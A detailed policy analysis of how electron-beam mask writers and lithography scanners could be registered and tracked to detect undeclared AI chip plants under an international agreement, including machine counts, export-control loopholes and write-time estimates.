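# Tracking electron-beam mask writers and their maintenance to detect undeclared chip production

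## What a mask writer does and why a secret chip plant would need one

An electron-beam mask writer is a machine that draws circuit patterns on photomasks, the master plates from which chipmakers print computer chips. Two Japanese companies and an Austrian one dominate the supply. If governments agreed to limit how many AI chips the world makes, they would need a way to check that nobody was making more in secret. A hidden chip plant would need masks, and somebody would have to write them. If inspectors knew of every mask writer in the world and monitored each one, they might make those masks hard to get.

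### From mask to chip

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Modern chips have as many as 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced printing machines. A printing machine called a scanner shines light onto a photomask, or mask, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies of that one layer cover the whole wafer. The optics shrink the image fourfold, according to Brainport Eindhoven, which promotes the region around ASML's headquarters, so a line on the mask is four times as wide as the line on the chip.

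Each layer has its own pattern and so needs its own mask. Sometimes it needs more than one, because chipmakers split a very dense pattern over two exposures. The masks for one chip design make up a mask set, which can't be used to print a different design.

Advanced scanners use either deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which passes through the mask, or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which reflects off it, so the two kinds of mask are built differently. Chipmakers use EUV for the layers with the smallest features and DUV for the coarser ones. At an industry panel covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025), the lithography consultant Harry Levinson said an EUV mask costs about six times as much as an optical one.

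A secret plant would need fewer masks than its output might suggest. Demand for masks depends on how many designs chipmakers bring out and much less on how many chips they sell, according to the fiscal 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Photronics, an American mask maker. A plant that printed one AI chip for years could work from one design's masks, though it would still have to replace them. Levinson told the panel that chipmakers need several copies of an EUV mask, partly because they must take masks out of use to clean and requalify them and partly because the masks wear out quickly. DUV masks with a protective film last longer, so a plant without EUV scanners could go longer between orders and run longer on masks stockpiled before an agreement took effect.

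### How a mask shop makes a mask

A mask shop, the factory that makes masks, starts with a blank. For an ordinary mask, the blank is a glass plate that the shop buys already coated with a film of chrome and a layer of resist on top, as the UCSB Nanofab Wiki's *Tutorial* describes. Resist is a material that changes where light or electrons strike it. The shop converts the chip designer's data into a format its mask writer can use, and the writer exposes the pattern in the resist. The shop then develops the resist, which removes part of it and leaves the pattern, etches that pattern into the chrome, and strips off the remaining resist.

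Staff then measure the widths and positions of the lines, inspect the plate for defects and repair what they can, for example by removing surplus material with a focused beam of electrons or ions. After a final cleaning, they attach a pellicle if the mask requires one, which is a thin transparent membrane that keeps dust off the pattern. Photronics sometimes has to complete the whole sequence and deliver the first masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the design.

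Mask shops write with either lasers or electrons, and the choice between them follows from optics. The smallest feature that a lens can resolve is

R = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in) and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. A shorter wavelength gives finer detail. The electrons in a mask writer have a wavelength thousands of times shorter than that of laser light, so wavelength hardly limits them. Chan-Uk Jeon, chief technology officer of the mask maker Tekscend, told the 2025 panel that the limits on mask detail come from the writer and the resist.

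Masks need fine writing despite the fourfold reduction, because designers surround the lines to be printed with much smaller marks, called assist features, which sharpen those lines but do not print on the wafer themselves. The panel discussed a survey result suggesting assist features of 15 nanometres or less for the newest EUV scanners, and Jeon thought the latest writers and resists could produce them.

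Electron-beam writers are slower and more expensive than laser writers. A Samsung speaker quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* said a single EUV mask takes 14 to 18 hours to write. Mask shops therefore use lasers wherever the features are large enough. Mycronic's brochure *The new SLX series* says lasers write 70 to 75 percent of the more than 600,000 chip masks made each year. Mycronic is a Swedish company that sells laser writers, but even if its figure is somewhat high, electron beams clearly write only a minority of masks. They are still used for the smallest features and the most critical layers, which an advanced AI chip needs.

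Electron-beam writers come in two main designs. A variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writer shapes one beam into small rectangles and triangles and writes the pattern one flash at a time, so writing time grows with the number of flashes. A multi-beam writer sweeps hundreds of thousands of small beams over the mask at once and switches each one on and off.

NuFlare Technology, a Japanese company whose predecessor was Toshiba Machine, sells VSB writers and has also developed a multi-beam machine. JEOL, a Japanese company better known for electron microscopes, makes VSB writers. IMS Nanofabrication, in Brunn am Gebirge, Austria, makes multi-beam writers. In *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (2026), IMS employees Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer report that the latest model has 590,000 beams and that multi-beam writing is at least ten times faster than VSB on the EUV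 masks for the most advanced chips.

These machines are used in two kinds of mask shop. Large chipmakers run in-house ("captive") shops, which make masks for their own plants and seldom sell to anyone else. Independent ("merchant") shops sell to many buyers; Photronics has eleven factories and had about 636 customers in fiscal 2025. The most advanced work is mostly done in-house. Jeon, who used to run mask development at Samsung, told the panel that chipmakers' own shops make the majority of EUV masks, and that nobody knows the price of the most advanced ones. The trade association SEMI put mask revenues at $5.561 billion for 2024, but the panel's moderator, Aki Fujimura, doubted that anyone could put a reliable number on the in-house part. An outsider looking for illicit masks would face the same difficulty, because an in-house shop can supply its own plant without the invoices, shipments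 and outside customers that could expose an independent shop.

### Why inspectors would look for undeclared plants

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and most proposals for an international AI agreement start from those chips. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the governing council could cap yearly production.

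An undeclared plant is a chip factory hidden from the inspectors of an agreement that requires its declaration. It would defeat a scheme that tracks chips from manufacture, because its chips would never be recorded and inspectors would not know to look for them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip goes into monitored facilities, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If a secret plant were running, they would have to keep searching, and hidden chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but satellites may miss smaller ones.

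In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older system of checks, built around the sites that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspections were going on. The agency later gained wider powers but still relied largely on outside leads. It investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them the main prompt was a tip from intelligence agencies. This record is a reason to expect any equipment register to supplement spies and satellites rather than replace them.

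Baker also describes three ways a state might make AI chips in secret. It could under-report the output of a declared plant, install undeclared machines in a declared plant, or build an undeclared plant. Tracking mask writers would not detect under-reporting, because a declared plant can print extra wafers from masks it already has. It is mainly relevant to undeclared plants, which Baker suggests looking for by searching satellite images for construction, inspecting suspect sites, and monitoring equipment suppliers' sales.

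Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a covert plant for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. As AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, smaller and simpler plants would become worth hiding. Even then, they argue, inspectors would find small hidden data centres harder to spot than hidden plants, so the search for data centres would fail first. This is a fair reason not to make chip-making equipment the top priority. The argument is weaker for a country that already has a chip industry, with trained engineers and machines that it could move or leave undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that tracking equipment would strengthen controls on chip plants as computing requirements fall.

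Chipmaking equipment is worth tracking because it accounts for much of a plant's cost and few firms can make it. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new plant. ASML, for example, spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing EUV scanners to market. The proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says an input is worth tracking if it has few suppliers, is very hard to copy, and is necessary for making frontier chips. When only one company makes a machine, it knows who received each one, and buyers usually have to come back to it for parts and repairs.

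Knowing who first bought a machine may not be enough to know who uses it. Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get around restrictions on who may use the older DUV machines that China is still allowed to import. By contrast, the Dutch government has blocked all sales of EUV scanners to China, a ban that IAPS counts among the most effective controls.

Mask writers are also few enough for inspectors to count. Mycronic says that about 500 machines, including laser writers, make the masks for all the world's chips, and that it built more than 50 of them. Tracking the masks themselves would be harder, because there are 600,000 a year and a finished mask is a plate that travels in a plastic case. Because masks are so easy to move, a secret plant could use a writer somewhere else, perhaps in a mask shop that inspectors already knew about.

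### What it means to track a machine

People who speak of tracking a mask writer may have any of three things in mind, and they call for different evidence.

The simplest form of tracking is to know that a particular machine exists, who owns it and where it is. Delivery records and a visit to check the serial number would establish this. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues would require each government to submit a register of locations, types, quantities and serial numbers within 120 days, then update it at least every 90 days. A register of mask writers would need similar entries.

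It also matters whether the machine still works. A mask writer in storage might be scrap, or it might need only one spare part to make masks again. Scher and colleagues address this problem in their chip rules by counting broken and discarded chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. For mask writers, service records could help, because owners cannot easily keep the machines running alone. Photronics warns its investors that it relies on a limited number of manufacturers to supply and repair its equipment, and that a failure to service it on time could seriously harm the business.

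The hardest thing to establish about a mask writer is what it writes and for whom. A working machine at a known address could make masks for a declared plant by day and for a hidden one at night. Baker suggests fitting instruments to chip-making machines to monitor how much they produce. On a mask writer, such instruments might reveal unexplained hours or plates, but they would not identify the chip. To identify it, an inspector would have to see the pattern itself. Customers give their patterns to mask shops in confidence, and these are often among their most valuable secrets, so chipmakers would probably resist such an inspection far more strongly than a check of serial numbers. If inspectors knew only the location and condition of every mask writer, they could not prove that a given shop had made an illicit mask, but they would know which shops had the machines to do it and whose records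 to ask for.

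## How much is known about where lithography scanners are

Governments have argued over scanners more than over almost any other chipmaking machine, so the records of where scanners are give some idea of what inspectors could hope to learn about mask writers. Those records are good for EUV scanners, which only ASML makes, but much poorer for the older machines that print China's AI chips.

### ASML's count of EUV scanners

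The best public figures come from ASML's response to a US accusation. In the spring of 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. ASML responded with a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", which it circulated among officials in Washington and which Bloomberg later reviewed. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports ASML's count of 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in China.

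An EUV scanner is hard to lose track of. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the price at $150–400 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report*, a scanner has 100,000 components and takes several planes to ship. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) adds that it is roughly the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. ASML, the manufacturer, argues that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company finding out.

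ASML also monitors the machines remotely. It told officials that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the EUV fleet, and that customers cannot relocate a scanner without its help because the handling is so specialised. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *ASML CEO富凯* (2026). If that is right, ASML already has the main information a register would need. Neither statement covers which chips the machines print.

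ASML made these claims about its own records while defending itself. A lost-connection alarm would alert ASML that a scanner had stopped sending signals, but would not show where the scanner had gone. The 26 decommissioned scanners presumably send no signals, so ASML must know about them some other way, such as from paperwork or from having taken them apart.

The case against ASML is weaker still. US officials offered no public evidence that a scanner was in China, and Gore-Langton notes that Washington had voiced the same suspicion before without producing any. The officials did allege, anonymously, that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China. TechSpot lists specialised transport equipment among the alleged exports. This would matter if true, because ASML's argument depends partly on customers being unable to move a scanner themselves. ASML denies having shipped anything made specially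 for EUV machines.

The dispute also showed that the manufacturer keeps the records. When the US government wanted to know whether a scanner was in China, it asked ASML. In the published accounts, neither side cited an outside register that could have settled the question, and Bloomberg described ASML as left to prove a negative. An inspectorate that relied on ASML in the same way would have a good list but could not check it independently without visiting the machines.

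Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also remotely disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, but it cited unnamed people rather than a published ASML document. The passages Bloomberg quoted from the 2026 document describe only detection. A treaty should not depend on a remote off-switch unless ASML demonstrates one to inspectors.

### The Shenzhen prototype

A correct count of whole machines can still miss scanners built from parts. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. Former ASML engineers working under false names built it, partly from components of older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The project aims to produce working chips by 2028.

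That date may be optimistic. The Center for a New American Security's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) warns that Beijing has a history of overstating its progress in chipmaking equipment, and gives 2030 as the earliest date for a commercially viable machine. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, August 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had produced no chips.

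Still, the prototype is consistent with ASML's count, because shipping parts from an old scanner to Shenzhen would not add an EUV machine to the list of those in China. Some of the parts may have come from DUV scanners, which ASML has sold to China legally for decades. The prototype is also consistent with ASML's statement that it never shipped EUV components to China, because a previous owner or a dealer could have resold the parts.

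Gilli, Gilli and colleagues argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that engineers with access to a scanner or its components could learn how individual subsystems work and why ASML arranged them as it did, but not how to make thousands of interdependent processes work together within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom. They would also lack ASML's supplier relationships and maintenance experience. Tom's Hardware calls it impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts. The Shenzhen prototype makes that claim look too confident but doesn't refute it, because the machine has yet to make a chip.

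A register of scanners would need to cover retired machines. Scher and colleagues propose a rule on certified destruction for AI chips. If a treaty applied that rule to scanners, owners would have to account for a retired machine's valuable parts as well as its frame. Inspectors could not follow all 100,000 components, but they could follow a few that are hard to replace. The American Enterprise Institute takes a similar view of export controls. It would control whole machines first, because assembling one from separately bought parts is much harder than buying a whole one, and add the vital components later.

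### Immersion scanners

A secret plant might not need EUV scanners. The most capable DUV machines are immersion scanners, which have water between the lens and the wafer to improve resolution. Chipmakers can use them to expose the same layer of a chip several times, a technique called multi-patterning, which prints features too fine for a single exposure. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners.

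Multi-patterning is slow and wasteful. The American Enterprise Institute reports that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a plant without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures for the dozen or so most critical layers. It cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, with yields as low as 20 percent. A government that wanted secret AI chips badly enough might accept these drawbacks. Avoiding EUV would also make the plant more dependent on a mask shop, because extra exposures often require extra masks.

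ASML makes about 90 percent of immersion scanners shipped, and Nikon of Japan is the other established supplier. Canon, also Japanese, makes scanners for coarser work. ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners in 2024, of which 129 were immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that close to 90 of those 129 went to China, for a total of $5–7 billion, or roughly $55–80 million each. The rate has stayed about the same since, at 130 immersion scanners a year according to James. At that rate, ASML ships more immersion scanners in two and a half years than there are EUV scanners in use.

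The total in China is much less certain. The American Enterprise Institute refers to "several hundred" machines. *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Shen Bo, ASML's country manager for China, once gave a figure of around 1,400, but he was counting all DUV scanners as well as metrology machines, which only measure wafers. An inspector using these numbers could easily be wrong by a hundred immersion scanners or more.

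An error of that size would matter because a small hidden plant could get by with a handful of uncounted scanners. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that the 90 or so machines bought in 2024 could process several million 7-nanometre wafers, based on a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures per machine per year. That is more than 20,000 wafers a year for each scanner, though real machines fall short of the ceiling and a plant also needs many other kinds of equipment.

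Market analysts estimate how many scanners are shipped, which doesn't help an inspector find a machine ten years later. TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) describes how the firm estimates shipments of each type of scanner from financial reports, suppliers' comments and its own analysis. It found that total shipments fell in 2025 while those of EUV machines grew. Such estimates are useful for checking whether a manufacturer's declared sales are plausible.

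Governments that license exports have better records for some machines, since an exporter normally has to name the buyer and the destination. The Netherlands has banned EUV sales to China since 2019, and it tightened its controls on advanced DUV scanners in September 2023. According to the American Enterprise Institute, it waited until September 2024 to widen those controls, which gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile equipment. Older scanners sold without a license before then may not appear in any licensing file.

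ASML probably has the best records of immersion scanners, though its public assurances concern only EUV. Fouquet says ASML has held nearly 100 percent of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years. That figure seems rounded up, since Nikon and Canon also make scanners, but it suggests that ASML's delivery records cover most of the machines in China. CNAS cites an expert who says the scanners need maintenance by ASML about every six months, so the company should learn twice a year where a machine is and whether it works. ASML would lose track of a scanner if the owner left it idle or repaired it without the company's help. It would also lose track of much of the Chinese fleet if the US Congress passed the MATCH Act, a bill that would ban servicing as well as sales.

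### SMIC's connected buildings

Even a complete list of addresses would not show what the scanners are used for. SMIC has two plants joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) say in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that, for production purposes, the two form a continuous cleanroom and so are in effect a single plant.

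US export rules treated two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge as separate plants. One makes advanced chips, including AI chips, and is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The other's operator says it makes only older kinds of chip, so it could import equipment that its neighbour could not, except for EUV scanners, which are controlled for the whole country. If SMIC sends wafers across the bridge for a few steps and brings them back, the restricted plant can use the other plant's machines without moving them. A register of machines would still list the correct address for each serial number, so it would not reveal this sharing.

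Patel and colleagues suspect that SMIC does this but don't prove it. They describe the track and doubt that the two plants share nothing. Their suspicion is reasonable, partly because they found the same arrangement elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up free to import nearly all advanced equipment, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips that is on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues link both companies to a network of plants around Huawei. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than all but three other buyers in the world.

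They also describe a simpler trick, in which a supplier delivers a machine to a warehouse and the owner later moves it to any plant, so the recorded address is wrong once the machine moves. CNAS likewise says that restricted companies can use machines bought before the controls began, or obtain them illegally from companies that the controls do not cover. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all plants in China as interchangeable and assume that they cannot control how a machine is used once it is in the country.

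This conclusion fits export controls, where a supplier in another country can rely on little except the buyer's promises. Inspectors under an AI agreement could be given the right to enter both of SMIC's buildings. They would then see the bridge and could declare the two a single plant, or ask for the records of every wafer that crossed. Mask writers would be harder to deal with, because a mask shop can supply a distant plant without any such track between them.

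### Scanners made in China

Foreign manufacturers' records cover only the machines they made, and by late 2026 China had begun making its own immersion scanners. Reuters identified the manufacturer in July as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from two older scanner developers, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The intended customers included SMIC and the memory-chip maker CXMT. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

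According to Reuters' source, these scanners are still far from matching ASML's and will probably need more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan noted that making a handful is different from making machines that chipmakers can rely on for thousands of wafers. Even if Aishengna meets its plan for 2027, it will build fewer than a sixth as many scanners as ASML ships in a year. Most immersion scanners in China will therefore still be foreign for some years, with foreign delivery records. But five untracked scanners would still matter to a small secret plant if they worked well.

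Tracking parts would not necessarily reveal Chinese-made scanners either. SMEE claims to buy more than 90 percent of the key components for its lithography machines within China, DIGITIMES reported in *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If this is accurate, foreign suppliers could give inspectors only a few leads. China's EUV development is further behind. A Chinese start-up has shown a prototype light source with 90 percent domestic components, but Tom's Hardware, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, judges it to be years from viability.

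Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Reuters learned its name from an anonymous source almost three years after the company was founded. Inspectors would need the company's production records to put its scanners on a register, and they would have to check those records against what they found at the chipmakers that bought the machines.

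## Variable-shaped-beam writers from NuFlare and JEOL

A secret plant that relied on immersion scanners would probably need a variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writer for its finest masks. Mask shops have used these machines since the 1980s, and many of the older ones may have changed hands or gone into storage. There is little public information on how many exist. The best available estimate is based on how many masks they write and how long each mask takes, which depends on how the machines draw.

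### How two apertures shape the beam

At the top of the machine, an electron gun fires electrons down at a metal plate with a square hole in it. The electrons that pass through the hole form a square beam. Lenses project an image of the square onto a second plate with its own hole. Between the plates, an electric field can push the beam sideways so that only part of the square lands on the second hole and passes through. By changing how far it pushes the beam, the machine can produce a rectangle of any width and height up to a maximum size. If the second hole has slanted edges, the machine can also produce triangles.

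More lenses then shrink the shape, and more electric fields steer it to the right spot on the mask. The beam exposes the resist there for a fraction of a microsecond. The machine then cuts off the beam, sets the next shape and position, and exposes the resist again. The steering fields can reach only a small area, so a moving stage carries the mask beneath the beam. The beam goes only to the places that need exposing.

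Before a mask is written, software has to break the chip designer's pattern into flashes. The conventional method, described in Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative*, cuts each shape into adjoining rectangles and writes each with one flash. A long straight line might take only a few flashes, but a curved assist feature takes many more because it is approximated by a staircase of small rectangles. As assist features became more complicated, masks took much longer to write and cost more. The eBeam Initiative, an industry group that promotes electron-beam mask making, spent several years teaching mask makers to let flashes overlap, so that fewer could make the same shape.

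### How long a mask takes

The time to write a mask is roughly

write time = N × (D / J + s) + overhead

where N is the number of flashes. D is the dose, the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs. J is the current density, or how much charge the beam delivers to each square centimetre per second. Dividing D by J gives the length of one flash. The settling time s is the pause between flashes while the electronics steady the beam in its new shape and position. Overhead covers loading the mask, calibrating the beam and some of the stage's movement.

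NuFlare's EBM-8000 has a current density of 400 amperes per square centimetre, so each flash lasts 50 nanoseconds with a resist that needs 20 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Assuming settling takes another 50 nanoseconds per flash, a mask with 300 billion flashes takes 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours, before overhead. NuFlare's engineers expected about that many flashes on masks for multi-patterned layers.

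The same calculation for other NuFlare machines shows roughly how much faster newer models are. *EBM-9000* (Takekoshi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2014) gives that machine's current density as 800 amperes per square centimetre. Its successor, the EBM-9500, reached 1,200. The times below assume the same resist, settling time and number of flashes for every model.

| Model | Current density (A/cm²) | Length of one flash | Time for 300 billion flashes |
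|---|---|---|---|
| EBM-6000 | 70 | 286 ns | 28 hours |
| EBM-8000 | 400 | 50 ns | 8.3 hours |
| EBM-9000 | 800 | 25 ns | 6.3 hours |
| EBM-9500 | 1,200 | 17 ns | 5.6 hours |

The gains were large at first but shrank, because a brighter beam shortens each flash but not the pause after it. A brighter beam also heats the resist, which distorts the pattern, so NuFlare had to add a heating correction to the EBM-9500.

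VSB writers take longer to write complicated masks. NuFlare's engineers expected some patterns to need more than a trillion flashes, which would take the EBM-8000 about 28 hours, while most of their customers wanted a mask written within 24 hours. A multi-beam writer takes about the same time however intricate the pattern is. According to *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000*, NuFlare designed its first commercial multi-beam machine to be faster than the EBM-9500 on patterns that need more than 500 billion flashes per pass. (Writers often go over a mask in several passes, each giving part of the dose.) Below that number, a good VSB writer can still be faster.

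### From MEBES to the EBM and JBX series

VSB technology goes back to a Japanese government project. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba belonged to a research association set up to give Japan a lead in chipmaking. The association developed the variable-shaped beam and a machine that used it. According to *わが社の歴史* (2015), NuFlare's company history in SEAJ Journal, the member companies then used this work to build their own mask writers. Toshiba passed the technology to Toshiba Machine, which produced its first VSB writer, the EBM-130V, in 1984.

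VSB writers stayed in second place for a long time. In the 1990s the American company Etec held 80 to 90 percent of the world market with its MEBES writers, according to the Society of Semiconductor Industry Specialists' *Electron Beam Mask Drawing Machine*. A MEBES swept a small round beam back and forth across the plate and switched it on wherever the pattern required. Drawing finer detail required a smaller spot, and therefore many more spots to cover the same area, while a VSB writer could fill a whole rectangle at once.

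Japanese companies overtook Etec after a second joint programme, which ran from 1995 to 1998. One important change was raising the accelerating voltage from 20,000 to 50,000 volts. Faster electrons repel one another less on the way down and scatter less in the resist, so they draw finer lines. They also react less with the resist, so each flash must last longer. Toshiba Machine compensated with more sensitive resists, and in 1999 released the EBM-3000, its first mask writer for volume sale. JEOL's JBX-3000 and Hitachi's HL-7000M followed in 2002.

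Toshiba Machine's chip-equipment business became NuFlare that same year. NuFlare released a better model roughly every two years, up to the EBM-9000 in December 2013 and the EBM-9500 in 2016. Its market share rose above 80 percent. When Toshiba took full control of the company in 2020, BNN Bloomberg (2020) still described NuFlare as dominating the market for mask writers.

Hitachi's machines are easy to overlook because the company is no longer among the main suppliers. In December 1999 it announced the HL-900M series (松岡, 中原 and colleagues, 2000, *高精度レチクル対応の電子線マスク描画装置*), a development of the earlier HL-800M. Inspectors who asked only NuFlare and JEOL for delivery records would miss any Hitachi machines that still work.

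VSB writers are still on the market. JEOL's American catalogue lists the JBX-3050MV, a 50,000-volt machine for standard six-inch masks. NuFlare has moved its most advanced work to multi-beam machines but has also revived an older VSB design as the EBM-8000P, for shops that make masks for older generations of chips. In *2019年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕（連結）* (2019), its results for the year to March 2019, NuFlare Technology had already said it expected demand for mid-range masks to grow. It also warned investors that it might have to keep developing single-beam machines if customers, including those in China, cared more about productivity than about finer features.

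### Masks for a plant without EUV

Mask shops now write EUV masks on multi-beam machines. Glen Scheid, who manages operations at the memory-chip maker Micron's mask shop, said there was "no doubt about it" at a 2024 panel covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*. He added that shops also use multi-beam machines for the most intricate immersion masks. But a plant without EUV scanners doesn't need EUV masks, and VSB writers can make most or all of the masks it does need.

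NuFlare built the EBM-9500, a single-beam mask writer, for the 7-nanometre generation, which includes the 7-nanometre chips SMIC makes without EUV. In *Electron beam mask writer EBM-9500 for logic 7nm node generation*, Matsui, Kamikubo and colleagues (2016) expected the number of flashes to grow explosively on a chip's critical layers, and hoped that multi-beam writers would arrive to handle them. They also expected chipmakers to print most layers with immersion scanners and multi-patterning. On the less critical of those layers, they expected the number of flashes to stay stable because the scanner could not print finer detail. They reported strong demand for a single-beam writer at this generation.

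It is harder to say how old a writer could be and still serve such a plant. NuFlare designed the original EBM-8000 to produce masks for chips with a half pitch (half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern) of 22 nanometres, which is a little coarser than a 7-nanometre process requires. Multi-patterning helps the older machine by splitting a layer across several masks, each with a coarser pattern. But the writer then has to place the lines on each mask accurately relative to those on the others, and NuFlare's engineers gave this as a reason for building a more accurate machine than the EBM-8000. A plant with an older writer might be able to draw every mask it needed and still lose many chips because the patterns didn't line up.

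For this reason, a commercial chipmaker would choose a newer writer. But a government that already accepted the poor yields of printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV might accept somewhat worse yields from an older one. An agreement that registered only the EBM-9500 and its closest rivals would therefore set the threshold too high.

The EBM-8000P blurs that line because NuFlare sells it in two versions. One is meant for chips of the 45- to 20-nanometre generations and allows larger flashes, so it needs fewer of them. NuFlare says this version is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an older writer such as the EBM-6000. The formula above would predict a bigger gain, presumably because settling and overhead take up more of the time on simple masks than the formula assumes. The other version is equivalent to the original EBM-8000. An export officer or inspector who knew only that a shop had bought an "8000P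 for mature chips" would not know which version had arrived.

### Estimating the number of machines

ASML could give Washington an exact figure for EUV scanners. The closest figure for VSB writers comes from NuFlare's company history, according to which the company had shipped more than 100 electron-beam mask writers by 2012. The history gives this total in connection with NuFlare's tenth anniversary, so it may exclude the writers Toshiba Machine shipped before 2002.

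After that, only sales figures are available. Mask-writer sales were ¥35.2 billion in the year to March 2015, according to NuFlare Technology's *有価証券報告書* (2015), and ¥38.7 billion in the year to March 2018, according to its *有価証券報告書* (2018). The following year's sales were the highest, at ¥52.5 billion. These figures seem to include parts and service. Sales over the seven years from April 2012 total about ¥290 billion, which is slightly overstated because two of the years use company-wide sales, which include other equipment.

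We can estimate the number of machines by guessing that a fifth of this revenue came from parts and service and that the average writer cost between ¥3 billion and ¥5 billion. Under these assumptions, NuFlare shipped another 45 to 80 machines in those years, bringing its total by March 2019 to about 145 to 180, including its first multi-beam writer. If NuFlare had 80 percent of the market, all makers together had shipped roughly 180 to 225. An error in the assumed price would change these estimates considerably.

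A second estimate of the number of machines uses the hours they spend writing. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) collected anonymous answers from 11 mask makers, both in-house and independent, for the year to June 2019. The companies made 599,536 masks and wrote 30 percent of them on VSB machines, at an average of 8.64 hours each. That makes about 180,000 masks and 1.55 million hours of writing, which 177 machines could have done by running for all 8,760 hours of the year. But machines stop for maintenance, calibration and lack of orders. If they wrote for 70 percent of the time, the companies had about 250 of them.

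The survey's average may be the weakest part of this calculation. If Fujimura and Willis averaged the companies' answers without weighting them by output, their figure could be far from the true average time per mask. Suppose one shop writes 1,000 simple masks in 4 hours each and another writes 100 difficult ones in 14 hours each. Averaging the two shops' times gives 9 hours, although the average mask takes less than 5. Correcting an error of that size would nearly halve the estimated number of machines.

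The 70 percent figure is also a guess. At 90 percent the estimate falls to about 200 machines, and at 50 percent it rises to about 355. Other errors would make the estimate too low. Respondents reported that about 94 percent of their masks were usable, so if they counted only good masks, their machines wrote about 6 percent more plates than the reported total. The estimate also omits shops that did not answer, idle writers, and writers that manufacturers kept for their own tests.

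Mycronic's figures for yearly mask output and the share written by lasers agree with the survey, but the company may have taken them from the same surveys. Its count of about 500 mask-making machines of all kinds is more useful, since it is large enough to include 200 or 250 VSB writers as well as the laser and multi-beam machines.

The estimates from sales and from working hours are close enough to be believable. The sales estimate is probably somewhat more accurate, because mask makers are unlikely to have had more VSB writers in use than the manufacturers had ever shipped. About 200 were probably in use in 2019, though 150 or 300 would not be surprising.

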